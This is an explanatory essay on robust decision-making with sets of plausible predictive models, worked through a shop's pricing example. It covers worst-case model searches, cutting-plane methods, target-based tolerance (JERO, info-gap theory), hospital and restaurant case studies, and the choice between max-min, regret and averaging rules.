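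The concavity condition fails for many stocking costs. If a shop pays for each unit of unmet demand, its cost is convex, because it stays at zero up to a point and then rises as demand grows. The shop can instead split the cost into linear pieces and solve the inner problem for each piece. With several products, each combination that might run short is a separate piece, so five products give 32 pieces and 20 give more than a million. Other classes need their own methods. For regression trees, Bonasera and Pisinger's algorithm finds the least favourable tree exactly without listing every tree.

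### Searching for the worst neural network

Computing the exact model set of a neural network is generally intractable, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a pool of trained networks. A pool is a poor substitute in the inner problem, because the least favourable model usually lies at the edge of the set, and ordinary training does not search for models there. If the shop refitted its straight line from a hundred random starting points, it would get the nominal line every time and wrongly conclude that a price of 12.5 guarantees 625.

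Cristian and colleagues search for the worst model directly, by adjusting the network's weights in small steps. While the training loss is below a threshold, each step makes the predicted result of the action worse, without regard to the data. When the loss exceeds the threshold, the steps reduce it until it is back below. The search runs for a set number of rounds.

For the shop's lines at a price of 12.5, the search would start from the nominal line and first lower predicted demand from 50 to 36.0, where it reaches the edge of the set. Each repair then brings the line back inside the set at a slightly different point, because the loss is more sensitive to the slope than to the level. Over many small steps, the line moves along the edge to the minimum predicted demand of just under 36.

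The printed algorithm compares the loss with ε, but it should use β + ε to match the definition of the set. For the shop, the threshold should be 134. A threshold of 90 would cut the real tolerance to 46 and raise the apparent guarantee at 12.5 from 448 to 499. With a tolerance of 10, the error would remove the protection, because no line has a loss as low as 10. The search would then only improve the fit and return the nominal line.

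A worsening step can carry the network just over the limit on the loss, and the search may end there, although Cristian and colleagues write that the method always enforces the limit. A careful implementation records every model that meets the limit and returns the worst of them. It should also check for a network with a lower loss than the nominal model, because this shows that the original training missed the minimum and β must be lowered.

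An alternative is to drop the limit and subtract a penalty for poor fit, with a weight λ:

$$\max_f\;c\big(v,f(v)\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal E(f)$$

Cristian and colleagues object that λ needs tuning for every action. The shop's lines show why. For a given λ, the search settles on a line whose loss exceeds the minimum by

$$\frac{p^2}{4\lambda^2}\left(\frac15+\frac{(p-8)^2}{10}\right)$$

With λ = 0.98, the effective tolerance is 90 at a price of 12.5 but only about 3 at a price of 8. A tolerance of 90 at a price of 8 would require λ = 0.19. If the shop used λ = 0.98 at every price, it would charge 9.75 and believe this guaranteed 570, but some lines in its set predict only 529. The price is still reasonable, since its true guarantee is almost as high as the best available.

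If the analyst can solve the penalised problem exactly, the figure can be corrected to give a valid lower bound on revenue. For any λ, this bound is the lowest value of revenue plus λ(ℰ − β − ε). It is valid because the added term is zero or negative for every model in the set. At a price of 9.75, the bound is 494 with λ = 0.98 and 529 with the best λ for that price. However, network training rarely solves the problem exactly.

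Cristian and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated stocking data with few variations to learn from. The simulated shop tried to place the same order every week and sometimes ordered less of one product. With the same base model and amount of training, the alternating search led to lower costs than the penalised one as they varied ε and λ. The comparison covers one simulated task and measures the cost of the decisions, not how close either search came to the worst model.

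### Adding the worst models one at a time

If there are only a few possible actions, the analyst can solve the inner problem for each and pick the best. For larger problems, Cristian and colleagues use a cutting-plane method. It starts with any action, finds the least favourable model for it, and puts that model on a list. It then finds the best action against the listed models alone, searches the full set for the least favourable model for this new action, and adds that model to the list. It repeats these steps until the search finds no model worse than those already listed.

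Starting from the nominal price, the shop would go through these rounds:

| Round | Price tried | Lowest revenue on the list | Lowest revenue in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.50 | – | 448.1 |
| 2 | 8.86 | 538.9 | 528.0 |
| 3 | 9.79 | 532.8 | 528.6 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 531.2 | 530.4 |
| 5 | 9.41 | 530.5 | 530.4 |

At a price of 12.5, the least favourable line is steep, so the best price against it is low, at 8.86. At that price a flatter line is less favourable, and the best price against both lines is 9.79. After five rounds, the method has narrowed the best possible guarantee to between 530.4 and 530.5, and it has needed only four lines from the infinite set.

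The two right-hand columns always bracket the answer, but Cristian and colleagues label the bounds the wrong way round. They minimise a cost. A short list contains fewer threats than the full set, so the lowest worst-case cost against the list is a lower bound on the true min-max cost. Any particular action's worst-case cost against the full set is an upper bound, because the best action can't have a higher worst-case cost. The shop maximises revenue instead, so the list gives the upper bound and the full set gives the lower. The mistake matters to someone who stops early, because only the figure from the full set is a guarantee.

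Cristian and colleagues state that the method reaches the best action if the worst-case cost G is convex in the action, and otherwise may reach only a local optimum. They advise starting from several actions when G is not convex. Even without convexity, the bounds remain valid if every iteration finds the true best reply to the list and the true worst model. A local search may instead find a reply that is best only in its neighbourhood, and the cost of that reply is not a valid bound.

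*On the convergence of cutting-plane methods for robust optimization* (2019) proves that cutting planes finish after a finite number of rounds for ellipsoidal sets of parameters. *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) presents the same loop and describes its performance as comparable to that of the duality approach. An analyst with a convex problem can therefore use whichever is easier to program. With a neural network, usually only the cutting-plane method is practical.

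### When the search misses the worst model

A search that misses the worst model makes the stated guarantee too high. If the shop's search at 12.5 found no line that predicted demand below 40, the shop would believe it was guaranteed at least 500, although a line in its set predicts 448. An unfinished search over the dual weights errs in the opposite direction, making the stated guarantee too low.

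The outer problem makes the error worse because it picks the action with the highest apparent guarantee, which favours actions for which the inner search has failed. Suppose the search works at every price except 11.5, where it finds only a quarter of the true penalty. The apparent guarantee at 11.5 is then 588, above the 530 at the robust price, so the shop charges 11.5, where the true guarantee is 491. The cutting-plane method does not prevent this, because it stops when the inner search fails to find a worse model, which happens very soon if the search is poor.

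Turbal and colleagues measured how much the search matters by testing recourse recommendations against three collections of neural networks, all with a training loss within 10% of the original network's. They built one collection by retraining with new random seeds, another by adding random noise to the weights, and the third by changing the weights adversarially until the loss reached the limit. On the home-credit data, 83% of the recommendations from an earlier method, T:Rex, held for every retrained network, but only 1% held for every noisy network and none held for every adversarial one. Checking these recommendations only by retraining would therefore have greatly overstated their robustness. The recommendations from Turbal and colleagues' own method held in all three tests, but required larger changes from applicants. On German credit data, however, at least 97% of T:Rex's recommendations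 held in each test.

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) explains why retraining a network misses many models that fit the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, begins with the inputs most strongly correlated with the outcome, so networks trained from different starting points tend to rely on the same inputs. In one illustration with three classes, neither an ensemble of trained networks nor random dropout of their connections produced a model that assigned a new point to the third class, although such a model could have fitted the training data well.

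Random changes to the weights have a different weakness. They underestimate the worst case, and the shortfall grows with the number of coefficients. In a linear model with 100 coefficients, a random point on the edge of the ellipsoid typically shifts a given prediction by only a tenth of the maximum, and the worst of 1,000 random points shifts it by about a third of the maximum. With two coefficients, as in the shop's line, the worst of 1,000 random points would come very close to the true worst case.

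An approximate search is acceptable if its error has a known limit. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) solves robust problems approximately using an inner search that comes within a stated error of the worst case. This works even if the uncertainty set isn't convex, provided the constraints are linear in the uncertain quantity. If the shop knew that its search never missed the worst case by more than 2 units of demand, it could subtract 2 from every floor. A gradient search through a neural network has no such known limit. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025) argues that, for non-convex problems in general, whether a solution is truly robust depends on the solver.

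### Checking the inner search

An analyst can start by running the search many times from different networks and keeping the worst result. If the results vary widely, probably none of the runs has found the minimum. Similar results are weaker evidence that the runs have found it, because they may all have missed the same models. It helps to give each run a different target. Schweighofer and colleagues run a separate search for each class that a model might predict, instead of relying on chance to find models with different predictions.

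The shop can do the same with demand levels. It picks a low figure for demand at 12.5, finds the best-fitting model that predicts this figure, and checks whether the model's loss on the real data is at most 134. The best line that predicts 36 has a loss of 132 and belongs to the set, but the best line that predicts 35 has a loss of 145 and does not, so the floor lies between 35 and 36. For a neural network, the analyst can add a heavily weighted artificial observation at the target figure and use ordinary training software. If the trained network passes the test, the floor is at least as low as its prediction. A failure is only weak evidence that the floor is above the target, because another round of training might have succeeded.

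The analyst can also test the search against models already known to be pessimistic, which might include last year's forecasting model, a simple line, or a curve that an experienced manager considers plausible. If one of them belongs to the model class, meets the loss limit and predicts a worse result than the search found, the search has missed the worst case. The analyst should add that model to the cutting-plane list and solve again.

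Small problems with known answers can expose programming errors, such as a threshold of ε instead of β + ε. On the shop's five observations, a correct program should return a price of about 9.35 and a guarantee of about 530. For a large network trained on squared error with a linear last layer, the last-layer method of Turbal and colleagues gives the exact worst case over that layer's weights, with the other layers frozen. Networks that differ only in the last layer are part of the full set, so a search over all layers should find a result at least as bad.

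Extra computing time is most useful for checking the action that the outer problem finally selects, because an action is more likely to be selected if the search has missed its worst models. The analyst can repeat the inner search for that action with many more starts and targets than would be practical in each round of the cutting-plane loop. If this finds a worse model, the analyst adds it to the list and resumes the loop.

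## Fixing a performance target and maximising the tolerance

So far the shop has fixed a tolerance and then worked out how much revenue it can guarantee. It could also start from the revenue it needs. Suppose rent and wages come to 500, so any revenue of at least 500 is acceptable. The shop can then look for the price that brings in at least 500 under the widest range of demand models.

Zhu and colleagues call this joint estimation and robustness optimisation (JERO). If τ is the highest acceptable cost, the problem is

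$$\max_{v,\;\epsilon\ge 0}\;\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad c\big(v,f(v)\big)\le\tau\;\;\text{for all }f\in\mathcal U_\epsilon$$

For revenue, every model in the set must predict at least τ. A decision with several requirements can have a target for each, and all the targets must then hold for the same model set.

### Targets for the shop

For the shop's straight lines, a price p meets the target as long as the tolerance is no more than

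$$\epsilon(p)=\frac{(100-4p-\tau/p)^2}{0.2+0.1\,(p-8)^2}$$

The bracket in the numerator is the margin, the number of units by which demand can fall short of the nominal prediction before revenue drops below the target. The denominator measures how loosely the data determine demand at that price. With a target of 500, the nominal price of 12.5 has a margin of 10 units, but a line can predict 10 fewer units there with an excess loss of only 45. At 8.8 the margin is 8 units, and a line that predicts 8 fewer units has an excess loss of at least 241. No other price requires a larger excess loss before revenue falls below the target, so the shop charges 8.8.

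The last two columns of the table assume that true demand is a straight line and that the noise is normal with a variance of 15. The last column also assumes a flat prior.

| Revenue target | Price | Largest tolerance | Chance that the set contains the true line | Chance that expected revenue reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.8 | 241 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 530 | 9.3 | 92 | 95% | 99% |
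| 550 | 9.9 | 42 | 75% | 95% |
| 580 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 28% | 79% |
| 600 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 8% | 65% |
| 625 | 12.5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Raising the target from 500 to 580 cuts the tolerance by 96%. A target of 625 equals the nominal model's prediction, so only the nominal price reaches it, and any error in the wrong direction makes the shop miss it. The problem has no solution for higher targets.

Each row also solves the max-min problem for the tolerance it shows. Zhu and colleagues therefore find the largest tolerance that meets the target by solving a series of ordinary robust problems. They start with an interval from zero to some large number and try its midpoint. If the best action meets the target at that tolerance, they keep the upper half of the interval, and otherwise the lower half. For a target of 500 and an interval from 0 to 1,000, the shop first tries a tolerance of 500, where the best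 guaranteed revenue is 471. At 250 it is just under 499, and at 125 it is 521, so the answer lies between 125 and 250. Ten robust problems are enough to find the tolerance to within one unit.

New data affects the two approaches differently. If the shop repeated all five sales and got the same results, every line's excess loss would double. With a fixed target of 500, the price would stay at 8.8 and the tolerance would rise to about 480. With a fixed tolerance of 90, the price would rise from 9.35 to about 9.8 and the guaranteed revenue from 530 to 548. A fixed target therefore turns new data into extra protection, even when the shop already has more than it needs, and the shop won't earn more from knowing its customers better unless it raises the target.

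### Where the target comes from

Zhu and colleagues argue that a cost target is more intuitive than the size of a set, because the statistical bounds that could justify a size are often loose or depend on doubtful assumptions. Their argument is convincing when the target comes from outside the analysis, such as from a loan repayment or a regulator's limit. The shop's owner can explain why revenue must reach 500, but would struggle to explain why the squared error may exceed its minimum by 90.

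If the shop wants to earn as much as it safely can, 500 and 580 are equally arbitrary targets, and the choice between them moves the price by more than 2. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting the target relative to the nominal model's optimal cost. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a target relative to the predict-then-optimise result. But the nominal result is itself an optimistic estimate, so a relative target is most ambitious when the data most overstate what the shop can earn. In the earlier example where true demand was 100 − 4p, half of the samples led the shop to fit 92 − 3p and to expect 705. A target of 90% of that is 635, more than the shop could earn at any price. The samples that gave 108 − 5p would have led to a target of 525.

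An owner without a natural target can compute the whole table before choosing one. Raising the target from 530 to 550 reduces the chance of success from 99% to 95%, while raising it from 550 to 580 reduces the chance to 79%. Many owners would probably stop at 550 or below.

### Portfolios and the Sharpe ratio

With normally distributed returns, the reversed problem turns out to be a standard one in finance. Rearranging the earlier formula for the lowest average return that the set allows, where r is the tolerance, turns the requirement that portfolio v earns at least τ into

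$$\frac{\hat\mu^\top v-\tau}{\sqrt{v^\top\hat\Sigma v}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{e^{2r}-1}$$

The left side is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the portfolio's expected return above a benchmark by the standard deviation of its return. The benchmark here is the target. The right side rises with r, so the portfolio with the highest ratio tolerates the largest r.

Suppose an investor must put everything into one of two funds. Fund A has an estimated return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and Fund B has 8% and 24%. With a target of 2%, the ratio of estimated return above the target to standard deviation is 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is the more robust choice. With a target of 4%, the ratios are 0.10 and 0.17, so the investor should choose B. Although B is more volatile, an investor who needs a high return has to take more risk to have a good chance of getting it. Raising the target lowers the tolerance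 of the better fund from 0.043 to 0.014.

### Reimbursing hospitals

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to a rural health insurance scheme in the Chinese province of Anhui. In 2015, 26 hospitals there admitted 25,500 patients with cerebral infarction, a type of stroke. The insurance paid about ¥102 million of the patients' ¥156 million in costs, and the share it paid ranged from 44% to 82% between hospitals. The researchers had to set a reimbursement level for each hospital so that the hospitals would serve at least as many patients in total, while the number at each stayed within limits.

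Zhu and colleagues divided the data into odd-numbered and even-numbered days. They used the odd days to fit a linear model that predicts each hospital's bed-days from average length of stay, treatment cost, number of beds and reimbursement, once with normal noise and once with a Poisson likelihood. The nominal plans needed about ¥92 million and ¥91 million respectively. They then set 15 budgets between ¥92.1 million and ¥104.9 million, found the plan with the largest tolerance for each, and counted how many constraints it violated on the even days. As the budget rose, the number of violations fell from 5 to 2 with the normal model and from 4 to 0 with the Poisson model.

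Some of this improvement may simply come from spending ¥10 million more. Zhu and colleagues don't report how a plan without robustness would have done with the same extra money, for example by paying every hospital a little more than the nominal plan does.

The test is also easy to pass, because the odd and even days cover the same hospitals in the same year and the fitted models barely differ. For ¥102 million, the Poisson version raises reimbursement to almost 100% at six hospitals, although none in the data received more than 82%. No one observed how many patients would come at those rates, so the check relies on the same linear relation that produced the plan. If hospitals with high reimbursement attract patients for some other reason, both halves of the data contain the same error.

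### Decision trees and the cases that share a leaf

Bonasera and Pisinger extend the method to regression trees, where the set is finite but may contain millions of trees. Suppose a restaurant has to order chicken for today. A tree estimates the cost of an order from the past days in the same leaf as today, so only those days, called the "query neighbourhood", affect the decision. The algorithm can therefore work with neighbourhoods instead of individual trees.

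Each neighbourhood has an entry level, which is the lowest excess loss of any tree that produces it. To calculate it, the algorithm fixes the questions that lead to today's leaf. Suppose the questions are whether it is a weekend and whether it is warmer than 15 degrees. The first splits off the weekdays and the second splits off the cool weekend days. The tree can subdivide each group in any way without affecting today's order, so the algorithm finds the lowest-loss subtree for each separately and adds up the losses. It stores these results because the same groups come up again on other paths.

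As the tolerance rises, new constraints appear only at the entry levels, so the largest tolerance is the first entry level at which no order can satisfy all the constraints. The restaurant is protected against every tree below that level, but not at the level itself.

The algorithm finds this point with a version of the cutting-plane loop that varies both the action and the tolerance. In each round, it finds the order that meets the target for the largest tolerance, considering only the neighbourhoods found so far. It breaks ties by choosing the order with the lowest cost under the nominal tree. It then adds a neighbourhood that enters at or below this tolerance and makes the order miss the target, and it stops when no such neighbourhood remains.

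For one day in June 2015, the nominal order was 32 units and the robust order was 36.2, with a cost target of 18.07. The algorithm needed only five of the 26,940 neighbourhoods that enter at or below the final tolerance. The robust order was larger because the fourth neighbourhood required at least 36.2 units. The fifth made the target impossible, since even its best order cost 18.40. It entered at a loss about 16% above the lowest, so the robust order met the target up to that point, whereas the nominal order failed at about 13%. Under the nominal tree, the robust order cost the restaurant 6% more.

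### How far the tree method scales

Bonasera and Pisinger ran the algorithm 129,600 times on simulated stocking problems. They varied the amount of data, the noise, the number of features, the target and the limits on the trees, and stopped any run that had to store more than a million subproblems. The algorithm solved every problem when the trees had depth two, and at least 94% of the problems for each target when they had depth three. At depth four it solved about 60% overall, but none of the problems with 200 past cases and two or four features.

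Nearly all the failures at depth four happened while the algorithm was searching for the nominal tree, before any work on robustness began. A faster way to find the single best tree would therefore help more than a better search for unfavourable ones. When the algorithm could find the nominal tree, the rest was quick. In a separate comparison with 200 cases and trees of depth two, it finished in 0.12 seconds using about three neighbourhoods, while listing all 141,351 neighbourhoods took 4.7 seconds.

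In the simulations, a more ambitious target more often left no solution, and it allowed less tolerance when there was one. Bonasera and Pisinger generated the data, so they knew the lowest achievable cost. When they set the target 10% above it, in about a fifth of the solved runs no order met the target even with zero tolerance. Such an order existed under the true distribution, but the few past cases in the nominal tree's leaf happened to look worse. With a target of twice the lowest cost, this happened in 8–10% of runs. The looser target also raised the median tolerance at depth two, among runs that had a solution, from 17% to 65% of the nominal loss.

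### A restaurant in Stuttgart

The real-data test used 765 daily records of chicken demand at a restaurant in Stuttgart. Bonasera and Pisinger trained on the first 459 days, used the next 153 to choose settings and the target, and tested on the last 153. A unit of unmet demand cost three times as much as a leftover unit. The target was the average cost of placing the same order every day, measured over the middle 153 days.

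| Method | Average order | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Days with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerance, trees | 36.9 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 22% |
| Nominal tree | 34.9 | 13.9 | 55.9 | 29% |
| Same order every day | 36.0 | 15.1 | 61.5 | 24% |
| Largest tolerance, linear model | 28.5 | 18.2 | 73.2 | 63% |

The robust orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss on average than the nominal tree's orders. The method maximises this quantity, so it could not have fallen, and only the size of the gain is informative. The cost in the worst tenth of cases fell by 8.3%, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The difference in average cost was not significant, and both methods kept the day's cost within the target on 81% of days.

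The lower cost on bad days may be due mostly to larger orders. The restaurant ordered two more units a day on average, and bad days are expensive because of shortages. Adding two units to every nominal order might have done as well, but Bonasera and Pisinger did not test this. The features also included each day's actual weather, which a restaurant would not know when ordering.

The linear version did badly because it treats average demand as certain. Its average cost exceeded the target despite its theoretical guarantee. The tree version's guarantee covers only the observed data and the chosen class of trees. Bonasera and Pisinger do not settle when it also holds for new cases.

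### Info-gap decision theory

Engineers asked how much error a decision can tolerate long before anyone applied the question to training loss. Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in books of 2001 and 2006, grew out of work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The theory starts from a best estimate and a family of sets that expand around it. An action's robustness is the size of the largest set in which the action always meets its requirement, and the theory recommends the most robust action. JERO has the same structure, with excess training loss as the measure of size.

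Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, contrasts info-gap analysis with min-max analysis. Min-max analysis evaluates the worst case, so the analyst must specify the limits of what is possible. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the models can be before the result becomes unacceptable, so an analyst can use it without knowing the largest possible error. Ben-Haim also emphasises that the best choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. Someone whose current technology is good enough should keep it, while someone whose current technology is certain to fail loses nothing by trying a promising but uncertain alternative.

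In the shop example, if the noise is normal with variance σ² and the prior is flat, the probability that price p reaches the revenue target is Φ(√(ε(p))/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The price with the largest tolerance is therefore also the most likely to succeed. Ben-Haim argues that the most robust option is also the most likely to succeed in many other situations. But the shop result depends on probabilities that info-gap theory sets out to avoid. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a similar worry about a related approach to policy analysis. They ask whether choosing robustly acceptable options seems sensible only because people implicitly think in probabilities.

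### The objection that robustness is local

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, showed that info-gap robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin rule and equivalent to an older concept, the radius of stability. In Sniedovich's picture, the acceptable models form a region around the estimate, and an action's robustness is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside that region. The calculation stops at the first failure, so models outside the circle don't affect the result.

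Suppose action A misses its target only if demand is between 5% and 6% below the estimate, perhaps because a supplier's discount lapses in that range. Action B meets the target unless demand is more than 10% below the estimate. Info-gap theory ranks B higher because B tolerates a larger error before it first misses the target. If the estimate could easily be wrong by half, A is the better choice. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, concludes that such a measure is unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nothing indicates which possibilities are more likely.

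Ben-Haim replies that starting from a model does not make the analysis local. If an action tolerates a large error, the analyst can be confident over a wide range, and if it tolerates only a small one, the analyst learns that confidence is not justified. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the analyst has to judge what counts as large and Ben-Haim offers no scale for that judgement. Without one, a robustness of 10% could be large or very small.

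The choice of scale can also determine the recommendation. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed uses of the theory in ecology in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, and one of their concerns was that analysts choose the form of the error arbitrarily. The shop could, for example, measure error as the percentage by which demand falls short of the nominal line. Revenue then falls by the same percentage at every price, so the price with the highest nominal revenue tolerates the most error. Whatever its target, the shop would charge 12.5, the same price it would choose if it ignored the error. For a target of 500, that price has a 96% chance of success, compared with over 99.9% for a price of 8.8.

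### Whether training loss escapes the objection

Using training loss answers part of the objection because the data determine the scale. A line needs an excess loss of 88 to predict 14 fewer units than the nominal line at a price of 12.5, but 980 to do so at a price of 8. Unlike a fixed percentage, the loss limit therefore allows predictions far from the estimate where the estimate is poor and keeps them close where it is good.

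If the loss corresponds to a likelihood, the models outside the set also fit the data less well than those inside. Stopping at the first failure is then more reasonable, because any failures further out involve less plausible models. The analyst can also convert the tolerance into a probability, as in the shop's table, to judge whether it is large. The conversion depends on the noise assumptions, and a percentage of misclassified cases can't be converted this way by itself.

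The vast range of possibilities remains a problem because the loss compares only models within the chosen class. With straight lines, a target of 580 gives a price of 10.9 and a tolerance of 9.8. If the class contains every possible demand curve, the same target gives a price of 10 and a tolerance of 9. These tolerances are similar but refer to different sets of models. At a price of 10.9, the class of all demand curves allows zero demand with no excess loss. Hayes and colleagues found that ecologists who used info-gap theory mostly varied the parameters of one model and typically ignored uncertainty about its structure. A JERO user who chooses a narrow class also ignores this structural uncertainty.

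### Allowing small misses

JERO also doesn't account for how far an action misses the target. On the day in June 2015, the restaurant's robust order had a cost of 18.53 under the neighbourhood that ended its guarantee, only 2.5% above the target. JERO would have treated a cost of 50 the same way.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, offer an alternative that has no sharp boundary. The decision-maker again sets a target, but the result may miss it by an amount proportional to how far the true distribution lies from the observed one. The method chooses the action for which this rate, k, is lowest. Adapted to models, the problem is

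$$\min_{v,\;k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad c\big(v,f(v)\big)\le\tau+k\,d(f,\hat f)\;\;\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F$$

where d is a measure of distance from the nominal model. Long and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In their experiments on portfolios and on stocking a network of locations, the solutions did better on new data by several measures.

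For the shop, let d be the square root of the excess loss. With a target of 580, the price falls from 10.9 under JERO to 9.15, where the nominal line predicts exactly 580. Any unfavourable error then makes the shop miss its target, but only slightly if the error is small.

| Excess loss of the least favourable line | Revenue at 10.9 (JERO) | Revenue at 9.15 (robust satisficing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 614 | 580 |
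| 5 | 590 | 568 |
| 90 | 510 | 530 |

JERO suits a shop that will lose its lease if revenue falls below 580. If each unit of missing revenue harms the shop about as much as the last, the lower price protects better against large errors, although the shop gives up 34 in revenue if the nominal line is right.

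## Worst case, regret or average

An analyst with a model set doesn't have to judge each action by its worst result. Suppose the shop narrows its set to three lines that all predict 68 sales at a price of 8, with slopes of −1, −4 and −7. The middle line is the nominal model, and each of the other two has an excess loss of exactly 90. The shop can charge 9, 10, 12.5 or 15.

| Price | Revenue, slope −1 | Revenue, slope −4 | Revenue, slope −7 | Largest regret | Average revenue |
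|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 603 | 576 | 549 | 312 | 576 |
| 10 | 660 | 600 | 540 | 255 | 600 |
| 12.5 | 793.75 | 625 | 456.25 | 121.25 | 625 |
| 15 | 915 | 600 | 285 | 264 | 600 |

The regret of a price under a given line is how much less revenue it earns than the best price on the list for that line. If the slope is −1, the best price is 15, which earns 915, so a price of 12.5 has a regret of 121.25. The minimax regret rule is to choose the price whose largest regret across the lines is smallest.

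Max-min gives a price of 9, which guarantees revenue of at least 549. Minimax regret gives 12.5, and so does maximizing the equal-weight average of the three revenues. The average leads to the nominal decision because revenue is linear in the slope and the three slopes average −4, the nominal slope. When the objective is linear in the uncertain parameter, as it is here, averaging over models that lie evenly around the nominal model adds no caution.

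### Regret and the list of options

Savage introduced the regret rule in 1951 because Wald's worst-case rule seemed too conservative (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*). The worst-case rule can make the decision depend on a situation in which every action does badly and the choice hardly matters. Suppose plan A costs a farmer 0 in a normal year and 100 in a drought, while plan B costs 90 and 99. The worst-case rule selects B, which saves 1 in a drought but wastes 90 in a normal year. Regret is the extra cost compared with the better plan for that year. Its largest value is 1 for A and 90 for B, so the regret rule selects A.

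However, regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the shop adds a price of 20 and sets demand to zero where a line predicts negative sales. The new price earns 1,120, 400 or 0, depending on the line, and none of the three rules picks it. But it raises the best revenue under the flattest line from 915 to 1,120, which adds 205 to the regret of every other price under that line. The largest regret rises to 326.25 at a price of 12.5 but stays at 264 at a price of 15, so minimax regret now picks 15. The other two rules still pick 9 and 12.5.

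If the shop can charge any price, the flattest line predicts a peak revenue of 1,444 at a price of 38. The minimax-regret price is then about 16.9, well above the nominal price. If the steepest line is right, the shop earns only 102 at that price, compared with 456 at the nominal price.

Menu dependence of this kind is sometimes reasonable, for example when a manager's boss will compare the result with the best available alternative. But the upper end of a list of prices is often arbitrary, and whoever writes the list can change the decision by adding a price that nobody will choose.

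### Ellsberg's urns and the axioms for max-min

Wald's defence of the worst-case rule was modest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his 1950 remark that a minimax solution is generally reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". This explains why someone might not average, but it doesn't show why judging decisions by their worst case is better than judging them by, for example, their largest regret.

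Ellsberg's thought experiment makes a stronger case. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the known urn for a bet on black implies that black has a probability below one half in the other urn. Preferring it for a bet on red implies the same about red, yet the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately.

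A set of probabilities can explain the choice. If a person thinks the probability of black could be anywhere from 40% to 60% and judges each bet by its lowest expected prize, either bet on the unknown urn is worth $40, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences fit this description. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. Four of their six axioms are standard:

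- A person can rank all acts consistently.
- Small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference.
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The other two concern mixtures, in which known odds decide which of two acts a person receives. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant lottery, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, for example, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

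They proved that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act f by

$$\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb E_P\big[u(f)\big]$$

The preferences determine the set C uniquely. The classical independence axiom applies to mixtures with any act, which reduces C to a single distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published the result in 1989, weakened the axiom because it doesn't account for hedging. Two acts may be equally good on their own while only one offsets the risk in a third.

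The theorem supports the form of the max-min rule, but it doesn't determine which models the shop should include. The set C comes from the person's choices, and it need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. The evidence about the unknown urn allows anything from 0 to 100 black balls. A person who applied max-min to all of these possibilities would value a bet on either colour at nothing. Someone who would pay $40 for such a bet also satisfies the axioms, with a smaller set. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, explain that the set reflects both information and taste. If two people have the same utility function, the one with the larger set is more averse to uncertainty. (The inclusion is reversed in their printed theorem.) The axioms therefore allow a tolerance of either 10 or 90. The argument for 90 comes from statistical coverage, and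 applying max-min to a set of that size is a further choice.

### The case for averaging

Savage also gave the best-known argument for using a single probability distribution. His 1954 axioms imply that a consistent person acts as if maximising expected utility under one distribution, even when nobody has supplied the probabilities. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, holds that if two actions have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Earlier, Ramsey and de Finetti argued that someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money.

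A defender of averaging can also answer Ellsberg that black and red should each have a probability of one half, because the information about the two colours is symmetric. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that most real problems lack this symmetry. There is no reason to give a 50% chance to the climate warming by at least four degrees, since the same reasoning would give 50% to at least five degrees. Savage's axioms require people to have a probability but don't specify its value.

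One example of the difficulty with averaging is a couple who entered their medical details into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The man's estimated ten-year risk ranged from 25% to 53%, and the woman's from 11% to 27%. An equal-weight average gives the man 36%. But two of the calculators gave the same figure as each other for the man, and again for the woman. If they share a formula, the average counts that formula twice.

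The shop has the same problem. If it lists the steepest line twice, the slopes average −4.75 and the price with the highest average revenue falls from 12.5 to 10. An equal-weight average therefore depends on the list of models, much as regret depends on the list of actions. Max-min and minimax regret don't change when a model appears twice. The problem could be severe when averaging over a million decision trees, many of them nearly identical.

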